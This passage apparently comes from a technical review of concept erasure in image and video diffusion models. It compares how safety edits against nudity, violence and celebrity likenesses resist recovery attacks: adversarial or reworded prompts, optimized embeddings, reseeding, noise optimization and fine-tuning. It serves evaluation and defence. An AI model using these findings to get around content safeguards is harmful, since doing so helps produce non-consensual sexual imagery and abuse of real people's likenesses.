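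Such recovery tests differ in what they change. Some change the wording of the prompt, by hand or with a search program. Others replace a word's embedding, the vector the backbone normally receives for that word, with an optimized one. A third group gives the model a partial picture of the concept to complete. Researchers can also keep the prompt and change the random noise that generation starts from, or train the edited model further and see whether the concept returns. A customer of a hosted service can reword the prompt, rerun it with new noise and sometimes upload a picture, but optimizing embeddings or retraining requires access to the model's weights.

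Recovering an erased concept doesn't prove that the model could still generate it after the edit, because a search with enough freedom can find an input that itself supplies the picture. Few of the later studies include a control for this like the one Pham and colleagues ran.

### One set of edits under several tests

Lu and colleagues ran most of these tests on the same edited models. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier found the erased concept. The last column instead gives the share of pictures of unrelated concepts that the classifier still recognized. RECE repeats a UCE-style edit, each time removing inputs that still bring the concept back. STEREO trains against adversarial prompts.

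| Edit | Plain prompts | Adversarial prompts | Optimized embeddings | Picture begun by the original model | Unrelated concepts recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
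| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven edits appear to succeed on plain prompts, but those results don't predict the results in the other columns. RECE is the most misleading case. It looks robust when tested only with adversarial prompts, but optimized embeddings recovered the concept more than half the time.

STEREO's resistance came with damage to unrelated concepts, as did that of gradient ascent and task vectors. After STEREO, the classifier recognized those unrelated concepts in only 52.8% of pictures. For comparison, it recognized the target concepts in 78.0% of the unedited model's pictures.

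In the test with unfinished pictures, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. A recovered church is therefore partly the work of the original model, which had already laid out the scene. But the model edited with gradient ascent produced the concept from the same unfinished pictures only 3.2% of the time, so the layout alone was not enough, and the model edited with UCE must have supplied much of the church itself. When the original model ran only five steps, UCE's rate was still 42.7%. STEREO's rate was 3.2% after five steps and 21.2% after ten, a weakness that the searches over prompts and embeddings had not revealed.

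In a related test, the model had to fill in a hidden part of a picture. The classification rates, from 61.7% to 69.1%, are hard to use because the classifier also saw the part that was never hidden. The CLIP score for the filled area alone is more informative. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 after UCE and 22.7 after STEREO. The model edited with task vectors had resisted optimized embeddings, but it still filled in a recognizable *Starry Night*.

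The study did not test nudity, and there is no reason to expect the same rates for it. Nudity has many names and appearances, while a golf ball, one of the study's ten objects, has one usual name and one appearance.

### Many inputs lead to the same picture

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a prompt reaches the backbone as up to 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, and many different combinations of these numbers can produce the same picture. An edit such as ESD trains the model on only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, often the vectors for a single phrase.

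Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, make the problem precise. Let Δ be the squared distance between the original model's noise predictions for the word "nudity" and for the edit's replacement target. If training brings the edited model's prediction for "nudity" to within a squared distance δ of that target, and δ is smaller than Δ, then

‖ε̂_new(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂_old(zₜ, t, c)‖² ≥ (√Δ − √δ)²

With Δ = 9 and δ = 1, the prediction must have moved by a squared distance of at least 4. Successful training thus guarantees a real change for c, the wording used in training, but the inequality sets no minimum change for any other wording.

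The team then measured how erasing "nudity" with ESD changed the model's predictions for four related words. In the original model, the prediction for "naked" was close to the one for "nudity", while those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" were further away. The edit substantially changed the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" but barely changed the other three. Predictions from the noisiest step of generation, which the team used, are a crude measure of how the model represents a word's meaning, but the edited model's failures were consistent with them. On prompts that had always produced nudity before the edit, the edited model still produced it 20.4% of the time. Altering those prompts through a search raised the rate to 76.1%.

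Training on more wordings of a concept blocks more of the ways to reach it, and in earlier work broader definitions did make edits harder to get around. But each added wording changes weights that the model also uses for other content. Covering all the wordings related to "nudity", for example, means changing how the model responds to words for skin, bodies and bathing.

### The same prompt with another random start

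A concept can also return without any change to the prompt. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) generated one picture from each of 200 prompts for nudity, using the benchmark's fixed seed, the number that determines the starting noise. They then generated 20 more pictures per prompt from other seeds. The last column of the table shows how often nudity appeared in these later pictures, counting only prompts whose first picture had passed the nudity check.

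| Edit to Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nudity with the fixed seed | Nudity with 20 other seeds | Nudity after a first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues call this an illusion of safety, but the first two columns show that one seed gave nearly the right average for most edits. A single-seed benchmark is therefore not badly biased, though it can't establish that an individual prompt is safe. If every prompt that ESD seemed to have fixed had the same 7% chance of failure on each try, 20 tries would bring nudity back at least once for 77% of them. The true share is probably lower, since failures tend to cluster in certain prompts, but a user who asks again still has a fair chance of success. SalUn's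 low rate came with a drop in its CLIP score on harmless prompts about people, from 0.247 to 0.200, the worst result among the edits tested.

The proposed explanation resembles the one for wording. An editor can make only a limited number of training updates without damaging the rest of the model, and it usually draws the starting noise for them at random. After the first few updates, most random starts no longer lead to nudity, so further updates on them contribute little to the erasure. The editor rarely draws the few starts that still lead to nudity.

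Komaei Koma and colleagues therefore choose the starts deliberately. For each update, they generate pictures from 20 random starts and let a classifier score each picture's nudity between 0 and 1. Start x then receives the weight

w(x) = A(x) / (Ā + γ)

where A(x) is its score, Ā is the average score of all 20, and γ is a tiny number that keeps the fraction stable when every score is close to zero. If four starts score 1 and the other sixteen score 0, Ā is 0.2 and each of the four gets a weight of about 5. The model trains only on the four highest-weighted starts. This lowered the rate of return after a first pass from 7% to 2% for ESD and from 4% to 0.5% for ACE. Two other edits, EAP and Receler, fell from 25% to 10% and from 12% to 6%. A different classifier from the one used in training measured these rates, and human checks agreed closely with it. Nudity still appeared in 60 of 4,000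 pictures from the best combination, and the team does not present the method as a guarantee.

Lu and colleagues found a similar effect in the sampling routine. With a common setting that adds no fresh noise after the start, the edited models almost never drew the erased concept. With an equally common routine that adds some noise at each step, the concept appeared in 13.0% of pictures after ESD-u, 16.9% after UCE and 20.4% after ESD-x. Increasing the noise beyond the usual level raised these rates to between 21.9% and 30.7%, although that test kept the best of several pictures. The extra noise also recovered a church in cases where searches over prompts and embeddings had failed, so even the test that is strongest on average can miss what another test finds.

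### How localized edits held up

If localization finds the part of a model that every route to a concept passes through, a localized edit should survive these tests better than one that only redirects a word. Two studies from late 2026 allow a comparison, but they tested the edits in very different ways.

Xiahou and colleagues tested SDXL Turbo with three fixed sets of prompts for nudity: the sexual prompts from I2P, a collection of 1,000 adversarial prompts, and prompts that a search program had optimized against Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table compares the average recovery rate on these sets with the share of plain requests for nudity that still succeeded, both at four denoising steps.

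| Edit to SDXL Turbo | Nudity on plain requests | Nudity on the three test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 30.6% |
| ESD | 74.9% | 27.3% |
| UCE | 69.4% | 25.5% |
| SAeUron | 75.2% | 11.4% |
| ConceptPrune | 28.8% | 2.8% |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 2.4% | 8.6% |

The three methods that locate neurons or sparse features before editing did clearly better than ESD and UCE on the test sets. Pruning did best, which Xiahou and colleagues attribute to its setting the relevant weights to zero. But the test was easy, since even on the unedited model the test sets produced nudity only about a third as often as plain requests did. After pruning, plain requests still produced nudity 28.8% of the time, about ten times the 2.8% recovery rate for the supposedly adversarial prompts. The columns use different prompts and perhaps different detectors, so the exact ratio means little, but the low recovery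 rate is not evidence of a robust edit when plain requests succeed this often.

The optimized prompts were weak here because they had been tuned to another model. Xiahou and colleagues did not adapt them to SDXL Turbo or to each edited version of it, and they note that such prompts transfer poorly. Across nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes, the prompts produced the concept in 31.1% of attempts with the unedited model, 25.0% after SAeUron, 12.9% after Concept Acupuncturist and 8.3% after pruning. For parachutes, the rate was higher after SAeUron than with the unedited model.

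CeFlune, by Li and colleagues, set a harder test. It erased six concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nine methods and ran five kinds of attack on each edited model. Three attacks altered the prompt, one supplied an optimized picture, and the team's own attack optimized the starting noise. Four of the five used the edited model itself to search for inputs.

| Edit to Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average recovery rate | Highest of the five |
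|---|---|---|
| UCE | 61.4% | 90.8% |
| AEGIS | 59.1% | 97.3% |
| ESD | 52.7% | 94.2% |
| ConceptPrune | 45.7% | 73.5% |
| SalUn | 41.5% | 71.0% |
| RECE | 40.0% | 66.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 30.1% | 62.1% |
| STEREO | 28.1% | 59.6% |
| CeFlune | 23.7% | 45.0% |

Pruning does much worse in this table. The same attack method recovered concepts in 61.3% of attempts when the search ran directly against the pruned model, compared with 8.3% on SDXL Turbo. The studies used different models and some different concepts, but much of the gap probably comes from whether the attack was tuned to its target. SAeUron was not among the nine methods, so these results don't show whether sparse features would have resisted the attack better.

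CeFlune has the lowest average attack success rate, without training on adversarial inputs. But the average makes every method look more resistant, because two of the attacks rarely worked on any of them, with mean success rates of 7.3% and 11.1%. Li and colleagues define resistance by the most successful attack. CeFlune still leads by that standard, but the attack recovered its erased concepts almost half the time. The strongest of the three prompt attacks succeeded about as often against CeFlune (26.6%) as against STEREO (24.8%) and AdvUnlearn (25.7%). CeFlune's lead comes from the attacks that used images and starting noise.

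Repetition must explain some of the noise attack's 94.2% recovery rate for ESD. The attack produced 30 candidate pictures per prompt and succeeded if any of them showed the concept. On plain prompts, models edited with ESD still drew the concept in 14% of pictures on average. At that rate, 30 independent tries would produce it at least once for 99% of prompts without any attack. The 99% figure overstates the effect because the candidates were not independent and the rate varied by concept. The attack also started from noise derived from real pictures of the concept. With random noise instead, the recovery rate for ESD fell from 95.4% to 60.8%. The recovered pictures somewhat resembled the real ones but did not copy them.

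Neither team designed an attack around how a particular edit works. Li and colleagues used each attack's public or default settings. Their searches adapted to each edited model's weights but not to its defence, so a determined attacker could presumably succeed more often than these rates show.

#### Whether location explains the resistance

Li and colleagues also applied CeFlune's training to randomly chosen modules instead of the located ones, a control that earlier fine-tuning experiments had lacked. The table shows the results for plain prompts and for the noise attack, averaged over the six concepts.

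| What changed | Concept absent on plain prompts | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full method) | 96.8% | 43.5% |
| Random modules, same number | 67.1% | 88.6% |
| Random modules, similar number of weights | 74.5% | 85.4% |
| Located modules, weights set to zero | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| Located modules, one loss term removed | 71.6% | 95.6% |

This is direct evidence that the choice of weights, not just their number, matters for a permanent edit. The evidence would be stronger if the random edits had been equally effective before the attack. They left the concept in a quarter to a third of plain pictures, so part of their high recovery rate reflects a weak edit. Random modules also gave a CLIP score about half a point higher on everyday captions, so there is some room to strengthen those edits.

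The last two rows show that an edit made in the right place can still be fragile. Zeroing the located weights removed the concept from most plain pictures but left it easy to recover. Training the same modules gave the same result when it omitted the term that keeps the model's prediction from moving back towards the concept.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training makes the recovery test part of the edit. In each round, the editor looks for an input on which the edited model still behaves like the original, then trains the model on that input, either alongside the concept's name or in place of it. AdvUnlearn, STEREO and AEGIS work this way.

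The best of these methods make nudity much harder to recover. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, attacked edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with optimized prompts. The recovery rate was 92% for ESD, UCE and MACE and 8% for STEREO. The *AEGIS* paper used the same attack method and found rates of 73.2% for ESD, 79.6% for UCE, 14.1% for STEREO and 8.5% for AEGIS.

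Results for a single method vary between papers. Under that attack, STEREO's rate was 3.7% for Lu and colleagues' objects and styles, 8% and 14.1% in the two tests on nudity, and 24.8% for Li and colleagues' six concepts. The AEGIS paper reports 3.5% to 12.1% for nudity under three attacks, whereas the CeFlune team measured an average of 59.1% for AEGIS. The concepts and attacks differ, but AEGIS left nudity in 42.5% of the CeFlune team's images even without an attack, so their copy of the edit was already weak.

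AdvUnlearn's recovery rates may differ between the two papers because different parts of the generator were edited. The *AEGIS* paper applied every method to the U-Net for a fair comparison, and AdvUnlearn's recovery rate for nudity was 64.8%. The version that Li and colleagues tested changed about 7 million parameters, which matches one block of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, and its average recovery rate over six concepts was 25.7%. If this explanation is right, adversarial training works better in the encoder, which every prompt passes through.

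#### The price of resistance

Estimates of the damage depend heavily on the measure. Chatthee and colleagues measured how far each edited model's images for everyday captions were from the original model's, with lower scores being better. STEREO scored 139.5, ESD 13.9 and UCE 4.05. In the *AEGIS* paper, STEREO's FID was 18.3, compared with 17.1 for UCE and 16.7 for the unedited model, which looks like a mild loss. Both results can be right, because a model can keep a good FID while drawing quite different scenes from before. Lu and colleagues found a drop in recognition of unrelated concepts, which suggests that the loss is more than a change of style.

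Chatthee and colleagues mostly blame the training that follows the search, because it moves the weights without a firm limit. Their own edit pushes the concept's keys and values in cross-attention away from their old directions and stops once they have moved far enough. Its damage score was 1.43, but optimized prompts recovered nudity in 83% of attempts and optimized embeddings in 20%. DUO, which trains a model to prefer safe pictures to unsafe ones, was a better compromise on these tests, with recovery rates of 47% for prompts and 1% for embeddings and a damage score of 6.4.

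AEGIS tries to limit the damage during training by correcting each update. Let g be the gradient that erases the concept and r the difference between the current weights and the original ones. Whenever a step along g would carry the weights further from the original, the method replaces g with

ĝ = g − ω · (⟨g, r⟩ / ‖r‖²) · r

At ω = 1 this removes the entire component of g along r, so a small step no longer increases the distance from the original weights. Smaller values remove less, and the method keeps ω low early in training so that the correction interferes less with erasure. Because the correction uses only the weights, it needs no images of the content to be preserved. In its own paper, AEGIS reached an FID of 17.4, better than AdvUnlearn's 19.3, with far lower recovery rates.

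Adversarial training can also take a long time. To erase parachutes, Li and colleagues needed 53 hours with AdvUnlearn, 2.7 hours with STEREO, 36 minutes with CeFlune and 1.4 seconds with UCE. ESD, which does no adversarial search, took 3.5 hours, so the search need not take up most of the time.

### What later training brings back

A model that resists attacks through its inputs can still relearn an erased concept through training. Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods, then briefly fine-tuned each edited model on pictures in that style. CeFlune had been the most robust edit in their attacks, but its share of pictures without the style fell from 99% to 6.5% after 50 updates and to zero after 100. With ESD, UCE, ConceptPrune and SPM, which adds small trained modules to the network, between 1.5% and 18.5% of pictures were still free of the style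 after fine-tuning.

AdvUnlearn was the exception, falling from 92% to 72.5%. The later training changed only the attention layers of the U-Net, while AdvUnlearn's edit seems to have been in the text encoder, so the training may have left the edit in place and only compensated for it. Nobody tested whether retraining the encoder as well would have undone the edit.

The speed with which Van Gogh's style returned does not by itself show that the edited models had kept it. The experiment had no model that had never learned the style, and generators can learn new concepts quickly, as they do when users teach them a face with DreamBooth. To show that an ability had survived, researchers would have to compare how fast an edited model relearns a concept with how fast an unedited one learns a comparable concept for the first time.

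If an erased concept returns after the model is trained on unrelated pictures, it is harder to explain the return as new learning. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by George and colleagues that reported this. Such a return would mean that an owner could undo an edit by accident while adapting the model for a harmless purpose, much as fine-tuning on safe pictures raised the unsafe rate of models trained on curated data.

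Distillation trains a new model to imitate an existing one, often so that it can generate pictures in fewer steps. It might remove what remains of an erased concept or preserve it. A new network that learned only from the edited model's pictures would have no examples of the concept. But developers often start the new network from a copy of the old one's weights, which could carry over whatever the edit left behind. The experiments on SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL, do not show which happens, because Xiahou and colleagues edited the model after distillation. A useful test would erase a concept first, distil the edited model both from scratch and from copied weights, and run the same recovery attacks on each new model.

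## Do nudity, violence and the likenesses of real people respond alike?

Many of the tests so far involved erasing churches, parachutes or Van Gogh's style. There is good reason to doubt that the results apply to unsafe content, or that results for one unsafe category apply to another. Nudity consists of a few body parts that look much the same in every picture, and detectors such as NudeNet look for those parts. Violence depends on what people are doing to each other. A likeness is one face among thousands that differ from it only slightly, so an edit has to remove that face without altering the similar ones.

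The instructions that researchers give to automated judges reflect this. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, the judge rates nudity by how much anatomy is visible and, if a picture shows several people, rates the most exposed person. For violence, the judge has to distinguish a harmful act from a calm soldier, a peaceful protest or cooperative training.

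Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, tested whether unsafe categories have anything in common inside the text encoder. They wrote 30 unsafe phrases for each of the seven I2P categories and turned each phrase into a vector. They then found the main directions in which a set of these vectors points, and measured how well those directions cover other phrases:

Coverage = average of ‖Uᵀφ(s)‖² / ‖φ(s)‖²

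Here φ(s) is the vector for phrase s, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors along the chosen directions. Coverage is 1 if the phrases lie entirely within those directions and 0 if they lie entirely outside. Directions taken from six categories covered the seventh much less well than they covered the six, and adding more directions did not close the gap. The unsafe categories, judged by the angles between them, were about as unrelated as random harmless topics, whereas groups of dog breeds were clearly related.

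This may explain why removing a single "unsafe" direction had no effect when Friedrich and colleagues tried it. They had averaged that direction over nine categories. In their training experiments, nudity varied with the amount of unsafe data, but hate and self-harm did not.

Park and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate unsafe phrases from ordinary ones. It caught 94.5% of new unsafe phrases and wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary ones. It also wrongly flagged 27.0% of harmless phrases about subjects such as combat sports, historical conflict and medical emergencies. Most of those subjects border on violence, so an edit against violence probably risks affecting more harmless content. However, the experiment covers only the text encoder, and a backbone could still use the same parts to draw very different unsafe scenes.

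### Nudity and violence in two autoregressive models

In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues published the most direct comparison of nudity and violence. They used LoCo to make the same kinds of edit against each in two next-scale models, Infinity-8B and HunyuanImage-3.0. One kind swaps in a neutral prompt at the located combinations, and the other fine-tunes the model at those combinations.

Jiang and colleagues generated pictures for all 4,703 I2P prompts, counted nudity with NudeNet and violence with Q16, and computed FID on 10,000 everyday captions. The table gives the number of detections, with FID in brackets. The other methods do not restrict their changes to located combinations. S-VARE fine-tunes the whole model, and CAT steers the model's internal activity. Jiang and colleagues adapted ESD, MACE and EraseAnything from diffusion models.

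| Edit | Infinity-8B, nudity | Infinity-8B, violence | HunyuanImage-3.0, nudity | HunyuanImage-3.0, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 211 (29.3) | 1,282 (29.3) | 652 (26.4) | 1,066 (26.4) |
| ESD | 144 (32.1) | 845 (32.6) | 326 (29.1) | 682 (29.9) |
| EraseAnything | 118 (30.9) | 684 (31.1) | 244 (27.7) | 520 (27.9) |
| MACE | 103 (31.1) | 612 (31.5) | 198 (28.2) | 458 (28.8) |
| EAR | 163 (95.0) | 687 (86.6) | 239 (88.5) | 615 (82.3) |
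| S-VARE | 82 (30.1) | 384 (32.5) | 151 (27.8) | 366 (28.4) |
| CAT | 25 (170.7) | 300 (170.7) | 48 (125.6) | 274 (125.6) |
| LoCo, no training | 55 (52.4) | 251 (46.2) | 80 (48.3) | 245 (44.6) |
| LoCo, fine-tuning | 75 (29.9) | 306 (30.1) | 112 (26.9) | 298 (27.1) |

Neither nudity nor violence was consistently harder to remove. Localized fine-tuning cut nudity by 64% and violence by 76% in Infinity-8B, but in HunyuanImage-3.0 it cut nudity by 83% and violence by 72%. The version without training removed more of both but greatly reduced image quality.

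Part of the difference between the models comes from what NudeNet counted. Its "common" category, which apparently covers body parts that are not specific to either sex, accounts for 482 of the 652 original detections in HunyuanImage-3.0 but only 20 of the 211 in Infinity-8B. Without these detections, localized fine-tuning cut nudity detections by 62% in Infinity-8B and 74% in HunyuanImage-3.0. The HunyuanImage-3.0 figure is then close to the one for violence.

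Localization helped more clearly with violence than with nudity. In Infinity-8B, 75 nudity detections remained after localized fine-tuning and 82 after whole-model fine-tuning with S-VARE, a difference that could be chance. For violence, the counts were 306 and 384. LoCo's training also includes a term that protects unrelated concepts, which may account for some of the gap. The localized version was much faster, taking 6 minutes instead of 35.

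The violence counts are hard to interpret below about 300. According to Jiang and colleagues, CAT often produces generic clothed figures whatever the prompt, yet Q16 still flagged 300 of the pictures it produced with Infinity-8B. If most of those flags are false alarms, the 306 that remained after localized fine-tuning could be mostly false alarms too. At the 9% false-alarm rate estimated by Schramowski and colleagues, there would be even more false alarms, about 420. Someone would have to look at the pictures to tell whether the fine-tuning removed nearly all the violence or Q16 is too crude to show what is left.

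There is also less evidence that violence has a stable location. Jiang and colleagues checked whether different prompts and random starts lead to the same combinations, but nudity was the only unsafe concept they included. LoCo's neutral prompts replace an unsafe concept with "a person", a natural counterpart to a naked person but not to a fight between two people. In OrthoEraser's tests, suppressing sparse features removed nearly all nudity but left well over a third of the pictures that Q16 had flagged.

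The best sign of a localized mechanism for violence comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose method, AEGIS, is unrelated to the adversarial training method of the same name. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, they traced both violence and nudity to a small set of attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. Steering only those heads cut the recovery rate to 0% for violence and 3% for nudity on the type of prompt they designed the defence for, and to at most 9% on other attacks. They had to search for the heads again in each new model.

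### Male and female nudity

Most studies treat nudity as one concept. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, tried to split it in two. Their method, SAEParate, is a sparse autoencoder like SAeUron's with an extra layer in the encoder and an extra term in its training:

Loss for picture i = −average over j of log [ exp(uᵢ · uⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ · uₖ / τ) ]

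Here uᵢ is a unit vector that summarizes the autoencoder's features for picture i, weighted toward the places where cross-attention links the picture to the concept's name. The average runs over other pictures j with the same label, the sum runs over all other pictures k, and τ is a constant. The loss is small when pictures with the same label activate similar features and pictures with different labels don't.

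The team trained the autoencoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4's activity for 5,000 everyday captions and a few prompts containing "naked woman" or "naked man". They then suppressed the features for one label at a time and counted exposed breasts and genitals in the images generated from I2P's sexual prompts.

| Edit | Female nudity detected | Male nudity detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 340 | 14 |
| SAeUron against "naked woman" | 253 | 19 |
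| SAeUron against "naked man" | 242 | 15 |
| SAEParate against "naked woman" | 89 | 14 |
| SAEParate against "naked man" | 266 | 0 |

SAeUron failed to separate male from female nudity. Its edit against naked men removed no male nudity, and removed slightly more female nudity than its edit against naked women did. SAEParate mostly separated the two, although its edit against naked men also removed 22% of the female detections. General picture quality barely changed.

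A feature labeled "nudity" may cover only part of the concept, and the usual benchmark would not reveal this. About 96% of the original detections were female, so an edit that removed all female nudity and left all male nudity would look almost perfect on these prompts. The result for men is also weaker, since removing 100% of the male detections means removing only 14.

The separation came from labels that the researchers supplied. It shows that the layer's activity contains enough information to distinguish naked men from naked women, but the generator may not handle them separately without that training. The results also don't show that the separated edits would survive an attack. Kim and colleagues tested attacks on the removal of objects, and optimized prompts cut SAEParate's removal rate from 94.9% to 49.7%.

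The evidence for a localized mechanism is stronger for nudity than for violence. LoCo found nearly the same combinations for nudity across prompts, and several teams have reduced nudity by suppressing a few features. Those features seem to form an overlapping group, and an editor who suppresses only one of them should check which bodies it applies to.

### Erasing a famous name

To erase a celebrity, an editor usually teaches the model to treat the person's name as a generic phrase. The list in *UnHype* (2026), for example, pairs each celebrity with "a man" or "a woman". A bare name is a narrow training target, so *A Concept is More Than a Word* adds everyday contexts to both sides:

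Loss = E ‖ε̂_new(zₜ, t, "Henry Cavill waving") − ε̂_old(zₜ, t, "a man waving")‖²

The edited model learns to predict for the actor what the original predicts for any man doing the same thing. Adding contexts improved a GPT-based score for celebrity erasure by roughly 50%.

Researchers measure the result with a face classifier, usually one from the company GIPHY that recognizes about 2,300 celebrities. They ask for the erased people and for others whom the model should still be able to draw. *SELECT* (2025), which tested 200 celebrities split into these two groups, combines the results in one score:

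H = 2 / [1 / (1 − A_erased) + 1 / A_kept]

Each A is the share of pictures in which the classifier recognizes the requested person. An edit that erased every target but left only half of the pictures of other people recognizable would score 67%, and one that ruined every face would score zero. Choosing a specific substitute for each celebrity, instead of "a person" for everyone, raised the score from 82.0% to 88.0% with the editing method SPEED but lowered it from 87.3% to 86.3% with MACE.

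The score does not measure whether a model still produces a picture of someone when asked for a person who has been erased. Farashah and colleagues erased one, five or ten celebrities and checked for faces separately. More than 98% of the pictures contained a face after erasure with UCE, compared with 66% to 74% after ESD.

Wei and colleagues ran the same methods on celebrities and on the seven I2P categories in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which allows a rough comparison. Concept Ablation (CA) is another fine-tuning method. "Similar" celebrities are the five closest to the erased one, according to ChatGPT.

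| Edit | Celebrity absent when named | Celebrity absent when described at length | Similar celebrities still recognized | Unsafe content absent when named | Unsafe content absent when described at length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 92.5% | 82.2% | 47.1% | 60.6% |
| CA | 71.0% | 89.2% | 87.2% | 59.5% | 66.0% |
| ESD | 96.8% | 97.9% | 68.6% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
| UCE | 99.7% | 99.7% | 81.4% | 62.4% | 66.7% |
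| MACE | 97.3% | 97.6% | 89.5% | 81.4% | 65.5% |

Celebrity likenesses were far easier to erase than unsafe content. UCE removed almost every celebrity requested by name, but when unsafe images were requested just as directly, the edited model still produced about 71% as many as the original. The results for unsafe content are averaged over all seven categories, so they don't show how nudity and violence compare.

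The second column helps explain why names are easy to block. Even the unedited model rarely drew a recognizable celebrity from a long description that left out the name. For most celebrities, the name is nearly the only way to request the face in words, so blocking it blocks most ordinary prompts, whereas nudity can be requested with many more names and descriptions. But if almost no other wording produces the face even before the edit, these tests can't show whether the edited model has forgotten it.

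The similar-celebrity column is less reliable. After CA and MACE, the classifier recognized more of these people than before the edit, but erasing one celebrity is unlikely to improve images of the others. So differences of a few points may mean little, though ESD's drop to 68.6% probably reflects real damage.

MACE does worse on FID. When Upman and colleagues compared methods for erasing Marilyn Monroe, pictures of four other celebrities had an FID, measured against the original model's pictures, of 71 to 76 after MACE and 4 to 6 after CARE. This can be consistent with the earlier result, because a picture can change a lot while the face in it remains recognizable.

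CARE worked less well on Melania Trump. The CLIP score between her pictures and her name fell from 29.8 to 21.9, while Marilyn Monroe's fell from 27.7 to 17.7. Pictures of Anne Hathaway also changed slightly more than with the older method, AdaVD. Upman and colleagues think that Melania Trump's likeness overlaps more with the faces they were trying to protect. In a smaller test, relaxing that protection erased her more thoroughly, whereas erasing Bruce Lee needed no such adjustment, so one setting may not suit every face.

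Celebrities' likenesses faded quickly in Zarei and colleagues' tests on FLUX, which is good evidence that the route from the name to the face is localized but weak evidence about where the model stores the face itself. Tests that count recognizable faces in video, such as those in *EraseSAE* (2026), have the same limitation.

### Photographs of private people

A model usually hasn't learned to link a private person's name to their face, so there is nothing to erase. Someone can still abuse that person's likeness by uploading a photograph of them. The written request then only has to describe the change, as in the example of Pikachu and the sunglasses.

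Editing a model so that it can't reproduce any face it receives would also prevent people from brightening a family photograph or changing the background of a portrait. The model can't distinguish these uses from abuse based on the face alone, because the difference depends on the requested change and whether the person pictured agreed to it.

Users who have the weights can also add a face permanently with a technique such as DreamBooth. Jiang and colleagues restricted this training to the combinations that LoCo had found for the subject's general class, such as "dog". The model then reproduced the new subject more faithfully than after ordinary training, with less damage to similar subjects. Locating a concept therefore helps people add likenesses as well as remove them.

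An edit against nudity is more relevant than an edit against names to the non-consensual sexual pictures that Kamachee and colleagues describe, because the harm comes from what the model adds to an uploaded photograph. But all the nudity results above come from written prompts. A photograph gives the model a body, a pose and a setting, and Lu and colleagues found that edited models often completed an erased object when given a partly generated picture of it. A low nudity rate on I2P may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model would treat an uploaded photograph.

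## Do the findings carry over to video generators?

Some edits for image generators cannot run on newer video models. UCE rewrites the key and value matrices in cross-attention layers, but CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, two open-weight video transformers, have no separate cross-attention. Erasing a concept is also harder in video because the concept has to stay out of every frame, and harm can lie in a movement that no single frame shows. An edit can also make the clip flicker or jump even when each frame looks fine.

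Researchers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Suppose a model makes 100 clips of 50 frames each, and 20 of the clips show nudity in one frame. Only 0.4% of the frames show nudity, but 20% of the clips do. The percentage of clips is more useful for judging a safeguard, because a viewer can pause a clip at the frame that shows nudity, but many studies report the percentage of frames.

*CleanVideo* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both per-frame and per-clip results for edits to CogVideoX-2B. The erased object appeared in 1.4% of frames, but 10% of clips failed a stricter test that allowed no frame to show it. For painting styles, the figures were 36.4% of frames and 6% of clips. The frame figure could not be higher if both tests had applied the same criteria to the same clips, so they must have used different prompts or criteria, and even the object figures are only roughly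 comparable.

### CLEAR, an edit to one layer of the text encoder

*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* presents CLEAR, which searches the 24 blocks of the T5 text encoder for the one where a concept separates best from other content.

1. A language model writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a stunt performer over a desert with and without a parachute.
2. Every block k has an adjustable preference αₖ, which the method turns into a weight pₖ = exp((log αₖ + gₖ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log αⱼ + gⱼ) / τ). Here g is random noise, and τ falls from 1.0 to 0.1 during training, so the weight gradually collects on one block.
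3. A sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features learns to reconstruct the activity of the blocks that currently have the most weight.
4. Each feature receives a specificity, mᵢ = 1 − nᵢ / max(n), where nᵢ is its activation on the prompts without the concept.
5. The method sums the feature activations twice, weighted by m for the concept's share (S_concept) and by 1 − m for everything else (S_other). It then adjusts the preferences to reduce log(1 + S_other / S_concept) and the reconstruction error. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until one block wins.
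6. During generation, the method changes the activity h at that block to h′ = h − γ W_dec(z ⊙ m), where z holds the feature activations, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and γ is usually 10.

The specificity in step 4 is a crude measure. Suppose features for a person, a desert and a parachute have activations of 10, 2 and 0 on the prompts without the parachute. Their specificities are 0, 0.8 and 1, so the edit subtracts the desert almost as strongly as the parachute.

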